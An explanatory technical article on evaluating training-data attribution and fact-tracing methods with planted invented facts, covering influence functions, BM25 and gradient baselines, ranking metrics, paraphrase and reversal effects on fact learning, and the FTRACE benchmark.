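# Testing Training-Data Attribution with Planted Facts in Varied Wording

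## What a planted-fact test measures

Training-data attribution is the task of estimating which training examples a model's output depends on. A language model learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to get slightly better at predicting each next word in a large collection of text. Training keeps no record of what the model learned from each document, so attribution methods have to work it out afterwards. Engineers want this information to find the source of a model's errors and to choose better training data. It would also help decide which writers to pay when a model draws on their work. Fact tracing is attribution applied to a single factual statement. For example, if a model answers that Marie Curie came from Warsaw, the method has to identify the training documents that answer depends on.

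Fact-tracing methods are hard to check because, for most facts a model can reproduce, nobody knows which training examples it learned them from. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, created cases where the source was known. They chose facts that a model could not reproduce, wrote training examples stating them, and trained the model on those examples until it could. A fact deliberately added to a model through known documents is called a planted fact, or an "injected" fact in some papers.

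### One invented fact

Suppose a researcher makes up a harbour town, Port Velmora, and an architect, Ilse Tarnquist, who designed its lighthouse. The researcher writes four documents that state this fact and mixes them into a training set of 1,000:

- an encyclopedia entry: "Ilse Tarnquist designed the lighthouse at Port Velmora."
- a travel guide: "Before you leave Port Velmora, climb the lighthouse. Tarnquist drew the plans in a single winter."
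- an obituary: "The architect Ilse Tarnquist, whose Port Velmora lighthouse has guided ships since 1961, died on Sunday."
- council minutes: "The harbour board of Port Velmora paid I. Tarnquist for her lighthouse drawings and adopted them unchanged."

Each of these is a supporting document (often called a "proponent" in benchmarks), which is a training document that states the fact. Four differently worded documents state the fact, so it has a redundancy of four.

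After training, the researcher tests the model with three queries. A query is a prompt together with its correct answer, and here the answer is always "Tarnquist":

- "The architect behind Port Velmora's lighthouse has the surname"
- "Who gave the Port Velmora lighthouse its shape?"
- "Ships nearing Port Velmora steer by a tower from the drawing board of"

The researcher kept these phrasings, called held-out wordings, out of all four supporting documents. If the model answers all three correctly, it has learned more than a string of words. An attribution method then takes one query and ranks the 1,000 documents from most to least responsible for the answer. The researcher can score the ranking because they know which four documents contain the fact.

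### Why real facts give poor ground truth

Real facts are harder to use in these tests than planted ones, although text about them already exists. The model may have learned a fact before the training that the method examines. The new documents then add nothing, and the method should give them no credit. Akyürek and colleagues call this saturation. The model may also infer a fact that no document states. In their example, a model could learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that gives his birthplace as Honolulu. A benchmark that labels only sentences containing "Hawaii" would miss that source. With real facts, some text also always remains unlabelled.

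Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) show in *Under the Influence* that real facts are hard to remove from training data, even with careful filtering. They trained small models from scratch, some on Wikipedia and some on a collection of openly licensed text, and looked at facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They kept only facts whose two entities occur together at least ten times in the training text. For the facts a model had learned, they deleted every sentence that mentions both entities. They also deleted sentences that mention only one of the two, unless that entity was very common (30,000 mentions or more). Then they trained again. Accuracy on these facts fell from 20.5 percent to 17.3 percent on Wikipedia, and by 3.7 points from 18.8 percent on the other collection.

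The net figure slightly understates the loss, because the retrained model also got some facts right for the first time. On Wikipedia, the model lost 261 of the roughly 660 facts it had known. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to the removal of competing answers. For example, with Warsaw gone from the text, the model more easily picks Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. About 400 facts still survived the deletion of nearly every sentence that a reasonable person would have labelled as their source. The model may have learned some of these from sentences containing names that the deletion failed to match. It may have guessed others correctly or inferred them from related facts.

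In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), a model still answered many factual questions correctly in Persian after every Persian sentence containing both a fact's subject and its object was removed from the training data. The model was still exposed to the facts through broader context, and it could also transfer knowledge from another language. Removing a similar amount of text at random left accuracy almost unchanged, so the amount removed was not what mattered.

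With a real fact, an unexpected result has two possible explanations. If a method traces "Paris is the capital of France" to a sentence that mentions only Paris, the method may have failed, or the model may have learned from that sentence. Planting a fact can rule out some of these explanations in advance.

### The conditions a planted fact must meet

Inventing a fact is not enough by itself. The test has a known answer only if all of the following hold.

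1. The fact is new to the model. This needs a definition of knowing, and Akyürek and colleagues point out that there is no obvious one: does a model that gives the right answer 10 percent of the time know it? For real facts, their rule was that the answer must be missing from the model's three best guesses before training and come first afterwards. Invention is safer. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, went as far as adding new symbols to the model's vocabulary, so that no earlier text could have contained them.

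2. The model cannot infer or guess the fact. A document saying that one architect designed every public building in Port Velmora would spoil the example. So would a question with very few possible answers. In one of the tasks that Yu and colleagues built, every answer is one of two words, and the untrained model scores 50 percent.

3. Only the labelled documents state the fact. The other 996 documents must not mention Tarnquist's lighthouse at all. Sentences that carry several facts make the labelling harder, because a sentence chosen for one fact may quietly support another.

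4. The model has learned the fact. If it has not, there is nothing to trace. When Yu and colleagues gave the model a single document per rule in their two-answer task, it answered 55 percent of questions correctly, barely above chance. They dropped that setting, on the ground that attribution scores there would measure noise.

5. The queries use held-out wording. Yu and colleagues built another task around invented functions that always return the same value. Its queries begin "The output of", and they rejected any supporting document that contained those words. In the two-answer task they also changed the nouns: the training documents speak of suitcases and satchels, the queries of valises and holdalls.

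The learning condition is the easiest to overlook, because a document can state a fact clearly without the model learning it. The label comes from the text, so a separate measurement has to show whether the model learned the fact.

### Documents that state a fact and documents that matter

An attribution method can be used to find supporting documents, which state the fact, or influential documents, which the model's answer depends on. Papers often merge these two goals. A training document is influential if removing it, alone or in a group, would lower the probability the model assigns to the fact.

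The two sets can differ even in the Port Velmora example. The four supporting documents are influential as a group, because without them the model would have no way to know the answer. Each one may have little influence on its own. If the council minutes were removed, for example, the model could still learn the fact from the other three. A document that states nothing about Port Velmora can also raise the probability of "Tarnquist", such as a profile that repeats her surname twenty times or a set of quiz questions that gets the model used to answering with a surname.

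Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, measured the gap in a model of 8 billion parameters. They compared plain word search with TrackStar, their own method, which works from the model's internals. Word search was better at finding passages that state the fact. TrackStar was better at finding passages that raised the probability of the answer when the model took one more training step on them. Many of the passages TrackStar ranked highly did not state the fact, and instead strengthened the model's expectations about a type of relation, a common entity or a name. (Chang and colleagues reserve the word "attribution" for finding documents that state the fact and "influence" for finding documents that move the model. Here attribution covers both.)

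Sindlinger and colleagues saw the same pattern in their Wikipedia models. Among the ten sentences that their most consistent method ranked as most influential for a fact, 19 percent mentioned both entities and 66 percent mentioned only one. This is plausible, since single mentions are much more common than joint ones. It may also be partly an artefact, because their scoring gave extra weight to very short sentences, such as a place name followed by a date. The experiment used real facts, so it cannot fully separate the two explanations.

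A planted-fact test scores a method against the supporting documents. It directly tests whether the method finds where a fact is stated, and indirectly tests whether it finds what the model relied on. The conditions above guarantee that the supporting documents matter jointly. A retraining check is needed to determine how much each one matters and whether other documents matter too. In this check, researchers remove the documents that a method ranks highest, train the model again, and measure how far the fact's probability falls.

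### The families of methods

BM25 is a standard search-engine formula. It treats each document as a bag of words and scores it by the words it shares with the query, with rare words counting for more. For the Port Velmora queries, "Velmora" adds a lot to a document's score and "the" adds almost nothing. BM25 never uses the model, so it would return the same ranking even if the model had never trained on these documents.

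Representation similarity compares texts by their activations, the long lists of numbers that a model's layers produce as it processes text. The method ranks documents by how closely their activations point in the same direction as the query's. Researchers have to choose which layer and which position in the text to use. Akyürek and colleagues averaged over positions and tried several layers, while Yu and colleagues used the last position in the final layer. The reasoning behind the method is loose, because two texts can have similar activations even if the model learned nothing about either from the other.

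Training on a document changes a model's parameters so that the model predicts the document better. Gradient-based methods compute this change and compare it with the change that would help the model predict the answer to a query. If the two changes point in similar directions, training on the document should have made the answer more likely.

### The influence formula

Most gradient-based methods descend from influence functions, a tool from statistics. The score of document d for query q is

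I(d, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

L(q) is the model's loss on the query, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, so it is small when the model is confident and right. ∇L(q) is the gradient of that loss, a list of how fast the loss would change as each parameter moved. ∇L(d) is the same kind of list for the text of the document. The raised T means that we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products, after H⁻¹ has adjusted one of them. H is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes curvature, or how quickly the training loss rises when the parameters move away from their trained values. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, divides by that curvature.

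In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) derive the formula by giving document d a small extra weight ε in training and letting θ(ε) be the parameters that training settles on. With n documents of weight 1/n each, removing d means setting ε to −1/n. The gradient of the training loss is zero at a minimum, and it has to stay zero as ε changes. Differentiating this condition gives dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(d). Multiplying by ∇L(q) gives the change in the query's loss per unit of extra weight. They then drop the minus sign, as many others do, so that a helpful document gets a positive score. With this convention, removing d should raise the query's loss by about I(d, q)/n.

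A two-parameter example shows how the Hessian changes attribution scores. Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 1) and two documents have gradients (2, 0) and (0, 2). Without the Hessian, both documents score 2. Now let the curvature be 4 along the first parameter and 0.5 along the second. The first document scores 2/4 = 0.5, and the second scores 2/0.5 = 4. The second document scores higher because the rest of the training data constrains the second parameter only weakly, so one document can change it a lot.

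For a language model nobody can compute this exactly. Yu and colleagues trained 129.9 million parameters, a modest number, and the full Hessian for those would have nearly 17 quadrillion entries. The main methods differ in what they do about it:

- TracIn leaves the Hessian out and approximates how much the training steps on a document lowered the query's loss, by adding up gradient products at several saved stages of training, each weighted by the learning rate.
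- TRAK compresses every gradient by random projection and approximates the Hessian by a table of products of those compressed gradients.
- EK-FAC approximates the Hessian one layer at a time, building each block from two much smaller tables and then correcting its scale along the main directions.

The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum and that the curvature there is positive in every direction. Sindlinger and colleagues note that neural networks usually satisfy neither requirement. Mucsányi and colleagues reproduce an early test on images of handwritten digits, in which the predicted effect of removing an example matched actual retraining almost exactly for a simple linear classifier but only loosely for a small neural network. The formula also works poorly for facts repeated across documents, because it estimates the effect of removing one document at a time.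 Each of the four Port Velmora documents could have a small effect by itself even though the four together are the model's only source of information about the lighthouse.

### Scoring a ranking

Suppose a method ranks the 1,000 documents for the query "The architect behind Port Velmora's lighthouse has the surname", and the top ten come out like this:

| Rank | Document | States the fact? |
|---|---|---|
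| 1 | "The architect behind Brackmoor's lighthouse has the surname Lind." | no |
| 2 | Encyclopedia entry | yes |
| 3 | A history of lighthouses | no |
| 4 | Obituary | yes |
| 5 | A profile of another architect | no |
| 6 | Port Velmora tide tables | no |
| 7 | Travel guide | yes |
| 8 | A shipping forecast | no |
| 9 | A list of surnames | no |
| 10 | A recipe for fish soup | no |

The council minutes come in at rank 57.

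Recall@N, which Yu and colleagues use, is the share of a fact's N supporting documents that appear among the N top-ranked documents. Here N is 4 and two of the four supporting documents rank in the top four, so Recall@4 is 0.5. A random ordering would score about 4/1,000, or 0.004.

Recall@10 is the share of a fact's supporting documents that rank in the top ten. Three of the four documents supporting the Port Velmora fact are there, so the score is 0.75. The fixed cut-off limits the scores of highly redundant facts. If fifty documents state a fact, the top ten can hold only a fifth of them, so a perfect ranking scores 0.2. Chang and colleagues use the same name for the share of facts with at least one supporting document in the top ten. By their definition, the Port Velmora fact counts as a success. Two papers can therefore report very different values of Recall@10 for the same ranking.

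Mean reciprocal rank depends only on the rank of the first correct document. Here that rank is 2, so the reciprocal rank is 1/2. If the first supporting documents for the other two wordings are at ranks 1 and 5, the mean over the three queries is (1/2 + 1 + 1/5)/3, or about 0.57. The measure works well for someone who wants one good source to read, but poorly for someone who wants to delete a fact from the training data, because a method that ranks one supporting document first and the other three far down the list can still score 1.

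All of these numbers depend on how many documents the method searches. When Chang and colleagues tested their version of TRAK on real facts, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.401 with about 300 competing sentences per query, but 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences.

### Why the wording has to vary

If the researcher had been less careful and had asked "Who designed the lighthouse at Port Velmora?", the question would have shared the phrase "designed the lighthouse at Port Velmora" with the encyclopedia entry. BM25 would rank that entry first, but this would not be evidence about the model, because BM25 doesn't use the model. A gradient-based method might also rank the entry first, but it might be responding to the shared phrase. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier evidence that influence scores respond largely to surface features of text. Even a correct answer from the model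 would be ambiguous, because the model could have memorised one sentence.

Held-out wording removes the shared phrases, but it cannot easily remove the names. All three queries and all four supporting documents contain "Port Velmora", which is nearly enough for a word search to match them. Yu and colleagues likewise found that BM25 did well throughout their tests because the names of their invented functions appear in both the queries and the documents, however different the surrounding phrasing.

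Researchers have made word matching less useful in a few ways. Akyürek and colleagues gave each invented entity several written forms, so that "entity-4" in a query may correspond to "IV-entity" in a document. Yu and colleagues added lexical distractors, which are documents that copy the query's wording but contain nothing about the queried fact. The Brackmoor sentence at the top of the table is a lexical distractor. In *Select or Project?* (2026), the task is to match a paraphrase to its original, and the competing candidates are the texts that BM25 ranks as most similar to the paraphrase. Every candidate then shares many words with the query, so counting shared words no longer separates them well.

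These tests keep BM25 as a point of comparison because it is hard to beat for so little compute. On a set of 500 documents, Yu and colleagues ran BM25 in 5 seconds on an ordinary processor, while a single run computing EK-FAC and two simpler gradient scores took almost three hours on a data-centre GPU.

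## Whether a model learns a planted fact independently of its wording

A model can learn a planted fact in one wording but not another. A model trained on the four Port Velmora documents might finish the sentence "Ilse Tarnquist designed the lighthouse at", but give "Tarnquist" almost no probability when the researcher asks who gave the lighthouse its shape, so tracing that question would be pointless. Several groups have planted text in varied phrasings to find out when this happens. Most were not studying attribution, but their results help determine which facts an attribution test can use.

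### One biography or five

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work. Each biography had six sentences, one per attribute, each based on one of about 50 templates. They trained a model of 124 million parameters only on these biographies, going through them 540 times. Then they fine-tuned it (trained it further) on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?", and tested it with the same questions about the other half.

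With one biography per person, the model learned the text almost perfectly. It predicted the first token (a word or piece of a word) of each attribute correctly more than 99 percent of the time. But it answered only 9.7 percent of the test questions, and more than half of those were birth dates, which always came straight after the name. A model more than five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes, failed too. Varying the biographies made a large difference:

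| Biographies for each person | Test questions answered |
|---|---|
| One wording, fixed sentence order | 9.7% |
| One wording, one random order | 4.4% |
| One wording, five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% |
| Five wordings, random orders | 96.6% |

Reordering the sentences helped more than rewording them. To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li fed biographies to the trained models and used a very simple classifier to predict each attribute from the activations at several points in the text. For the model trained on one biography per person, the classifier predicted the employer correctly about 2 percent of the time until the position just before the text named it. The model had apparently learned to recall the employer from the attributes that came before it, such as the birth date and university. For the model trained on five reworded and reordered biographies per person,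 the classifier was nearly always right from the first position, before the text had stated any attribute. That model had linked the employer to the person's name, which is usually the only information a question gives.

Documents about other people also changed what the model could answer. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions about half of the people into the original training instead of saving them for later, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6 percent, even though each person had only one biography. Giving some people several differently worded biographies also raised accuracy for people who had just one. None of the added text mentions the person in the test question, so it influenced the answer without stating the fact.

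The experiment shows that a model can recall a text perfectly and still fail almost all questions about it. It does not show how common this is in larger models. The model tested was small and trained only on biographies, whereas an ordinary language model has been trained on millions of questions and answers before anyone plants a fact in it.

### Ten exposures and the forgetting that follows

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, planted facts in a more realistic setting. (This Chang is not the one who led the TrackStar work.) They took partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model with public training data, at 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and resumed training on the original data with invented passages inserted, for example about the fortieth government of Mars. One group of passages appeared ten times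 in identical form, 100 training steps apart. A second appeared ten times in different paraphrases, and a third appeared once.

Each passage had fifteen probes, which are sentences with the ending removed. Five repeated a sentence from the passage exactly, five reworded one, and five required combining several sentences. The researchers measured the log-probability of the correct ending after every training step.

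The log-probability on all three kinds of probe rose with each exposure, then fell until the next one. The gain was largest for exact sentences and smallest for combinations. With paraphrased passages, the gap between exact and reworded probes almost disappeared. Identical copies produced larger gains than paraphrases on every kind of probe, including the reworded ones, but the model lost those gains faster. By the end of the run, at step 2,000, the two groups had reached a similar level.

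To compare the rates of forgetting, they calculated how much of the gain was left t steps after the peak that followed the last exposure:

R(t) = [ℓ(peak + t) − ℓ(before)] / [ℓ(peak) − ℓ(before)]

Here ℓ is the log-probability of the correct ending, and "before" is the moment just before the first exposure. If ℓ starts at −10, peaks at −4 and later falls to −7, then R is 3/6, so half of the gain remains. R fell by roughly the same amount each time the number of steps since the peak doubled. Chang, Park and colleagues fitted a decay constant to this decline, with larger values meaning faster forgetting. For the 7-billion-parameter model after 500 billion tokens of training, the constant for exact probes was 0.25 with identical copies and 0.21 with paraphrases. For reworded probes, the constants were 0.25 and 0.23, and in a version trained on 1.5 trillion tokens both were 0.21. There is therefore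 only weak evidence that training on paraphrases slows forgetting when the probe is reworded.

The evidence for the forgetting itself is much stronger. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens and inserted known texts during chosen parts of training. A 1-billion-parameter model that received the texts only in the first quarter of training had not retained them by the end. One that received them only in the last quarter retained more than one that received them throughout. An attribution test therefore has to measure whether the model knows a fact in the same saved version that the test traces, because a measurement taken right after planting can be out of date.

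### When paraphrasing helps

Allen-Zhu and Li found that varied wording was essential, while Chang, Park and colleagues found that identical copies did at least as well. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* that the results differ because of batch size, the number of text sequences the model processes before each parameter update. Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiment used batches of 96 sequences, and the Mars experiment by Chang, Park and colleagues used 2,048.

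Lee and colleagues trained OLMo-2 models on documents published after those models' training data ended, inserting them at every step and filling the rest of each batch with general text. With batches of 64, repeating the original document helped a 7-billion-parameter model for about 20 exposures. After that, the model overfitted and its performance on inference probes, which require combining facts, dropped sharply. Rotating between the original and nine paraphrases extended the improvement to about 40 exposures. With batches of 256, repetition did nearly as well as paraphrasing on these probes and better on directly stated facts. Lee and colleagues suggest that the additional general text in a large batch prevents overfitting, so paraphrasing helps less. Paraphrasing slightly harmed their smallest model, which had 1 billion parameters.

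This explanation is plausible, but the earlier studies differed in more than batch size. Chang, Park and colleagues stopped at ten exposures, whereas the biography models saw each person hundreds of times. In the experiment with batches of 64, repetition was still helping at ten exposures, so ten might have been too few to reveal its drawback at any batch size. The biography study also counted correct answers to questions after fine-tuning, while Chang, Park and colleagues tracked log-probabilities directly.

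Wei and colleagues inserted invented biographies, each up to 256 times, into the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Some models were trained on exact copies and others on paraphrases. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on exact copies needed only 16 copies to recover a missing detail almost every time when the query supplied most of the biography, but it was much less accurate when the query supplied only the name. On these name-only queries, the model trained on paraphrases did better at high numbers of insertions. Attribution queries usually resemble name-only queries, so a test that uses exact copies and only long prompts may overestimate what the model knows.

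Models learned some planted details, such as occupations and email addresses, differently from others, and a model could retain one fact from a biography but miss another. A researcher who plants an article containing ten facts therefore has to check all ten.

Models trained on one version of a test question could not always answer another version. Wei and colleagues also inserted paraphrased questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and the models failed to answer the original questions. They inserted some items from WinoGrande, a test of working out which noun a sentence refers to, as multiple-choice questions and then tested the models on the same items as fill-in-the-blank sentences. Accuracy on the fill-in-the-blank versions fell as the number of inserted multiple-choice copies rose.

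### Paraphrases, other genres and bare lists

A paraphrase usually keeps the structure of the original. Lee and colleagues compared paraphrases with what they call auxiliary views, which are versions of a document rewritten as a blog post, a textbook chapter or an online question and answer. They kept the total amount of relevant text the same in every condition. Two kinds of probe tested stated facts: one measured the log-probability of a sentence's original ending, and the other was multiple choice. Further multiple-choice questions required inference. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter model after 100 steps with batches of 1,024:

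| Training text | Log-probability of stated facts | Multiple choice, stated facts | Multiple choice, inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the documents | −16.30 | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original, repeated | −10.00 | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Original and paraphrases | −10.33 | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Original, paraphrases and other genres | −9.56 | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Other genres only | −11.99 | 42.3% | 50.9% |

The model trained only on other genres scored highest on multiple choice but had the lowest log-probabilities of the four trained models, so a researcher who used only one kind of probe would draw the wrong conclusion about which training text worked best. Even the best condition raised accuracy on stated facts by only 8 points, so an attribution method would have had little to find for most of these facts. But the documents were research papers, court opinions and medical case reports, whose contents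 are harder to learn than the name of an architect.

*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) compared training on full documents with training on plain lists of facts. The researchers had GPT-4o invent events and write about each one as news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. They then trained existing Llama and Gemma models on batches in which about 5 percent of the samples were fiction. Models trained on lists of the people, places and details behind the events learned the least, as measured by multiple-choice questions, even though they had memorised the lists almost completely. Models trained on the documents learned more, even when the researchers left out one style. Because the lists formed a much smaller dataset, training also repeated them far more often, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of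 style.

The researchers kept a third of the events out of the training data, but accuracy on questions about those events rose almost as much as on questions about the events they included. This happened even though a filter had removed questions that a strong model could answer without reading the documents. The models may have learned what GPT-4o's inventions tend to sound like, or the events may have overlapped more than intended. A rise in accuracy after planting is therefore not enough to show that a model learned the planted facts. The test also needs questions about similar facts that nobody planted.

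### How firmly a model holds a planted fact

All of these experiments test for the fact with more or less direct questions. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether a planted fact affects a model's other answers. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents per fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One of the 24 facts was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then asked the model to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, and used another model to judge whether the answers fitted the false fact.

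In most cases the model's answers were consistent with the false fact, and it still held to the fact when told that its training had contained something untrue. The exceptions were mostly facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text. The facts generalised less well when Slocum and colleagues trained on paraphrases of a single description instead of varied documents.

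This is a reason to use attribution tests with planted facts that don't contradict what the model already knows, such as facts about an architect in a made-up town. When a planted fact contradicts the model's earlier knowledge, which of the two the model uses can depend on the wording of the question. The good results here also came from 40,000 documents about one fact. Planted-fact tests use far fewer, so researchers can't assume that the model will learn their facts as robustly.

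### The direction of a fact

Rewording a planted fact doesn't help a model recall it in reverse if every version presents it in the same direction. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they had GPT-4 make up names and descriptions of celebrities, paired them at random, and fine-tuned models on sentences combining them. Some sentences put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others put the description first. When the prompt reversed the order used in training, the correct ending was no more likely than random words.

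The failure depends partly on how the model learns. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in missing text, reached about 80 percent accuracy on one reversed task, while Llama scored zero. A modified form of fine-tuning raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which also greatly improved performance on reversed questions. They argue that the problem persists even in models trained on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare. A rare fact may appear in the training data in only one direction.

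Influence scores also depend on the order in which information appears. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) calculated how much artificial training sequences influenced a model's completion of a prompt. Scores were consistently high when phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion, and consistently lower when the order was reversed. For sequences pairing English with Mandarin in a 52-billion-parameter model, swapping the two languages cut the influence by a factor of at least ten, and the remaining influence may have been partly noise.

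Another test linked the made-up word "gleem" to "hydrogenium and oxium". When the sequence had the two in reverse order, deleting "gleem" from it barely changed its influence score, so the remaining influence did not come from the relation between them. These scores are only estimates, but they are consistent with what Berglund and colleagues found in the models' answers.

The Port Velmora example has this problem too. All three queries mention the lighthouse and ask for the architect. The travel guide and the council minutes also mention the lighthouse first, but the encyclopedia entry and the obituary name Tarnquist first. If the model learned the answer only from the travel guide and the minutes, a method that ranked those two highest and the other two near the bottom would correctly identify the model's sources, but its Recall@4 would be 0.5. The ranking in the previous section, with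 the encyclopedia entry second and the minutes 57th, would get the same score.

To avoid this, a researcher can write every supporting document in the same direction as the queries, or include both directions, label each document with its direction, and report recall separately for each. The second approach is more informative because it shows whether a method favours documents that could have taught the answer or just those that contain the right names.

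### Checking every wording before tracing

Before tracing anything, then, the researcher should measure the probability of the correct answer under every query wording. Yu and colleagues report their models' accuracy for the same reason, but an average can hide a wording that doesn't work. These invented figures show how that could happen with the Port Velmora fact:

| Query | Probability of "Tarnquist" before training | After training | After training, for a town in no document |
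|---|---|---|---|
| "The architect behind Port Velmora's lighthouse has the surname" | 0.001 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| "Who gave the Port Velmora lighthouse its shape?" | 0.001 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| "Ships nearing Port Velmora steer by a tower from the drawing board of" | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

The average after training is 0.42, but the model hardly recalls the fact under the third wording. The small rise under that wording is about the same for a town that no document mentions, so it probably reflects a general increase in the probability of the surname. Including that query would unfairly lower the attribution method's score.

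The last column is a control for the effect Kirchenbauer and colleagues found, where accuracy also rose on events the models had never seen. If "Tarnquist" became just as likely an answer for the other town under all three wordings, the model would have learned to answer lighthouse questions with her name, and the researcher would have to discard the fact.

If the model knows a fact under only one wording, dropping that fact makes the remaining scores easier to interpret but biases the test towards facts that models learn easily. Marking the fact and reporting it separately keeps that information. The model may have memorised one sentence whose phrasing happens to resemble the query, in which case the document containing that sentence may really be the source.

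## Finding the sources of short planted facts

Akyürek, Xiong and colleagues (2022) built FTRACE, the first quantitative benchmark for fact tracing, in *Tracing Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (later revised and retitled *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*). It has two halves: FTRACE-TREX, which uses real facts from Wikipedia, and FTRACE-SYNTH, which uses invented facts about numbered entities. Every query is a single short statement with a blank. On real facts, BM25 ranked a correct source higher than the methods that use the model, but on invented facts TracIn did better than BM25. The invented half has more varied wording, but the halves also differed in several other ways, so these results don't show that wording caused the reversal.

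### How FTRACE plants and traces a fact

The training text for FTRACE-TREX comes from TREx, a collection of Wikipedia abstracts annotated with the facts each sentence expresses. The queries come from LAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank statements built from templates. One query is "Mishal Husain works for ____", and the answer is "BBC". One sentence that supports this answer is about *Star Spell*, a series the BBC broadcast in 2005, where Husain took over as word pronouncer.

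Akyürek and colleagues then proceeded in five steps:

1. They turned the sentences into training examples. For each fact in a sentence, they made one example with the subject blanked out and another with the object blanked out. About 484,000 sentences became 1.56 million examples.
2. They looked for facts the model lacked by putting the queries, 31,479 in all, to mT5, a model of 580 million parameters that fills in blanks.
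3. They fine-tuned mT5 on the examples. In the first version of the paper, the share of queries with the right answer among the model's three best guesses rose from 24.3 to 47.4 percent.
4. They kept the queries that the model failed before fine-tuning and answered afterwards. A few of these may have changed by chance, but a rise of 23 points is far too large for chance to explain.
5. For each query, they had every attribution method rank a set of candidate sentences, and compared the rankings with the TREx annotations.

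A query has 83 supporting examples on average. Because each sentence exists in several blanked-out versions, its score is the highest among those versions.

### Why the candidate set gives an upper bound

TracIn needed about 15 minutes per query to score a few hundred candidates. At that rate, scoring all 1.56 million examples would take more than a month for a single query. Akyürek and colleagues therefore scored only a selection, made up of:

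- all of the query's supporting examples
- the 100 examples that BM25 ranks highest
- 100 random examples with the same answer as the query
- 100 examples chosen entirely at random

The BM25 results are included because they resemble the query without necessarily stating the fact. The examples with the same answer are included because attribution methods tend to pick such examples whether or not they are relevant.

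This selection can raise the score of a gradient-based or representation-based method but cannot lower it, because leaving out irrelevant examples never moves a supporting one down the ranking. Suppose twelve irrelevant examples rank above the first supporting one in the full collection, which puts it at rank 13. If only five of those twelve are in the candidate set, the supporting example moves up to rank 6, and its reciprocal rank rises from 0.08 to 0.17. The score on the candidate set is therefore an upper bound on the score for the full collection.

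Limiting the search to the candidate set doesn't help BM25, because the set contains all of its top 100 results. So a method that loses to BM25 on the candidates would also lose on the full collection. But a method that beats BM25 on the candidates could still lose to it on the full collection.

### Results on real facts

These are the mean reciprocal ranks on FTRACE-TREX, multiplied by 100. The methods that use the model took their gradients or activations from versions saved during either fine-tuning or pretraining (the model's original training on general web text). Each score is an average over three samples of queries.

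| Method | Saved versions used | Facts learned in fine-tuning | Facts learned in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | none | 77.55 | 77.62 |
| TracIn | fine-tuning | 48.56 | 64.18 |
| TracIn | pretraining | 62.38 | 54.45 |
| Representation similarity | fine-tuning | 64.29 | 51.21 |
| Representation similarity | pretraining | 60.59 | 50.42 |
| TracIn and representation similarity | fine-tuning | 58.52 | 65.91 |
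| TracIn and representation similarity | pretraining | 67.66 | 55.40 |

On the facts that the model learned in fine-tuning, the best model-based method scored 67.66, about ten points behind BM25. It added TracIn and representation similarity together. A crude baseline that ranks every example with the right answer first scored 14.50, so these methods did more than match answers. BM25 was better at ranking one good source first. On Recall@10, a combined score slightly beat it, 61.72 to 60.89, although the candidate set favours the combined score.

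BM25 won with its default settings, whereas TracIn needed a lot of tuning. Akyürek and colleagues compared the directions of the gradients and ignored their lengths:

score(d, q) = Σₜ cos(∇Lₜ(q), ∇Lₜ(d))

The sum runs over the saved versions t of the model. In the first version of the paper, which used the pretrained model and facts it had learned in pretraining, this form of TracIn scored 53.21. Without the normalisation it scored 31.23, because a few training examples with very large gradients ranked highest for many queries. The score was 34.13 when the loss included the marker that ends every answer, because this shared marker makes unrelated gradients look alike.

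Representation similarity worked best with the output of the model's embedding layer, which represents each token before the model has processed its context. Akyürek and colleagues conclude that much of the method's success comes from lexical similarity, which means its best version worked much like BM25.

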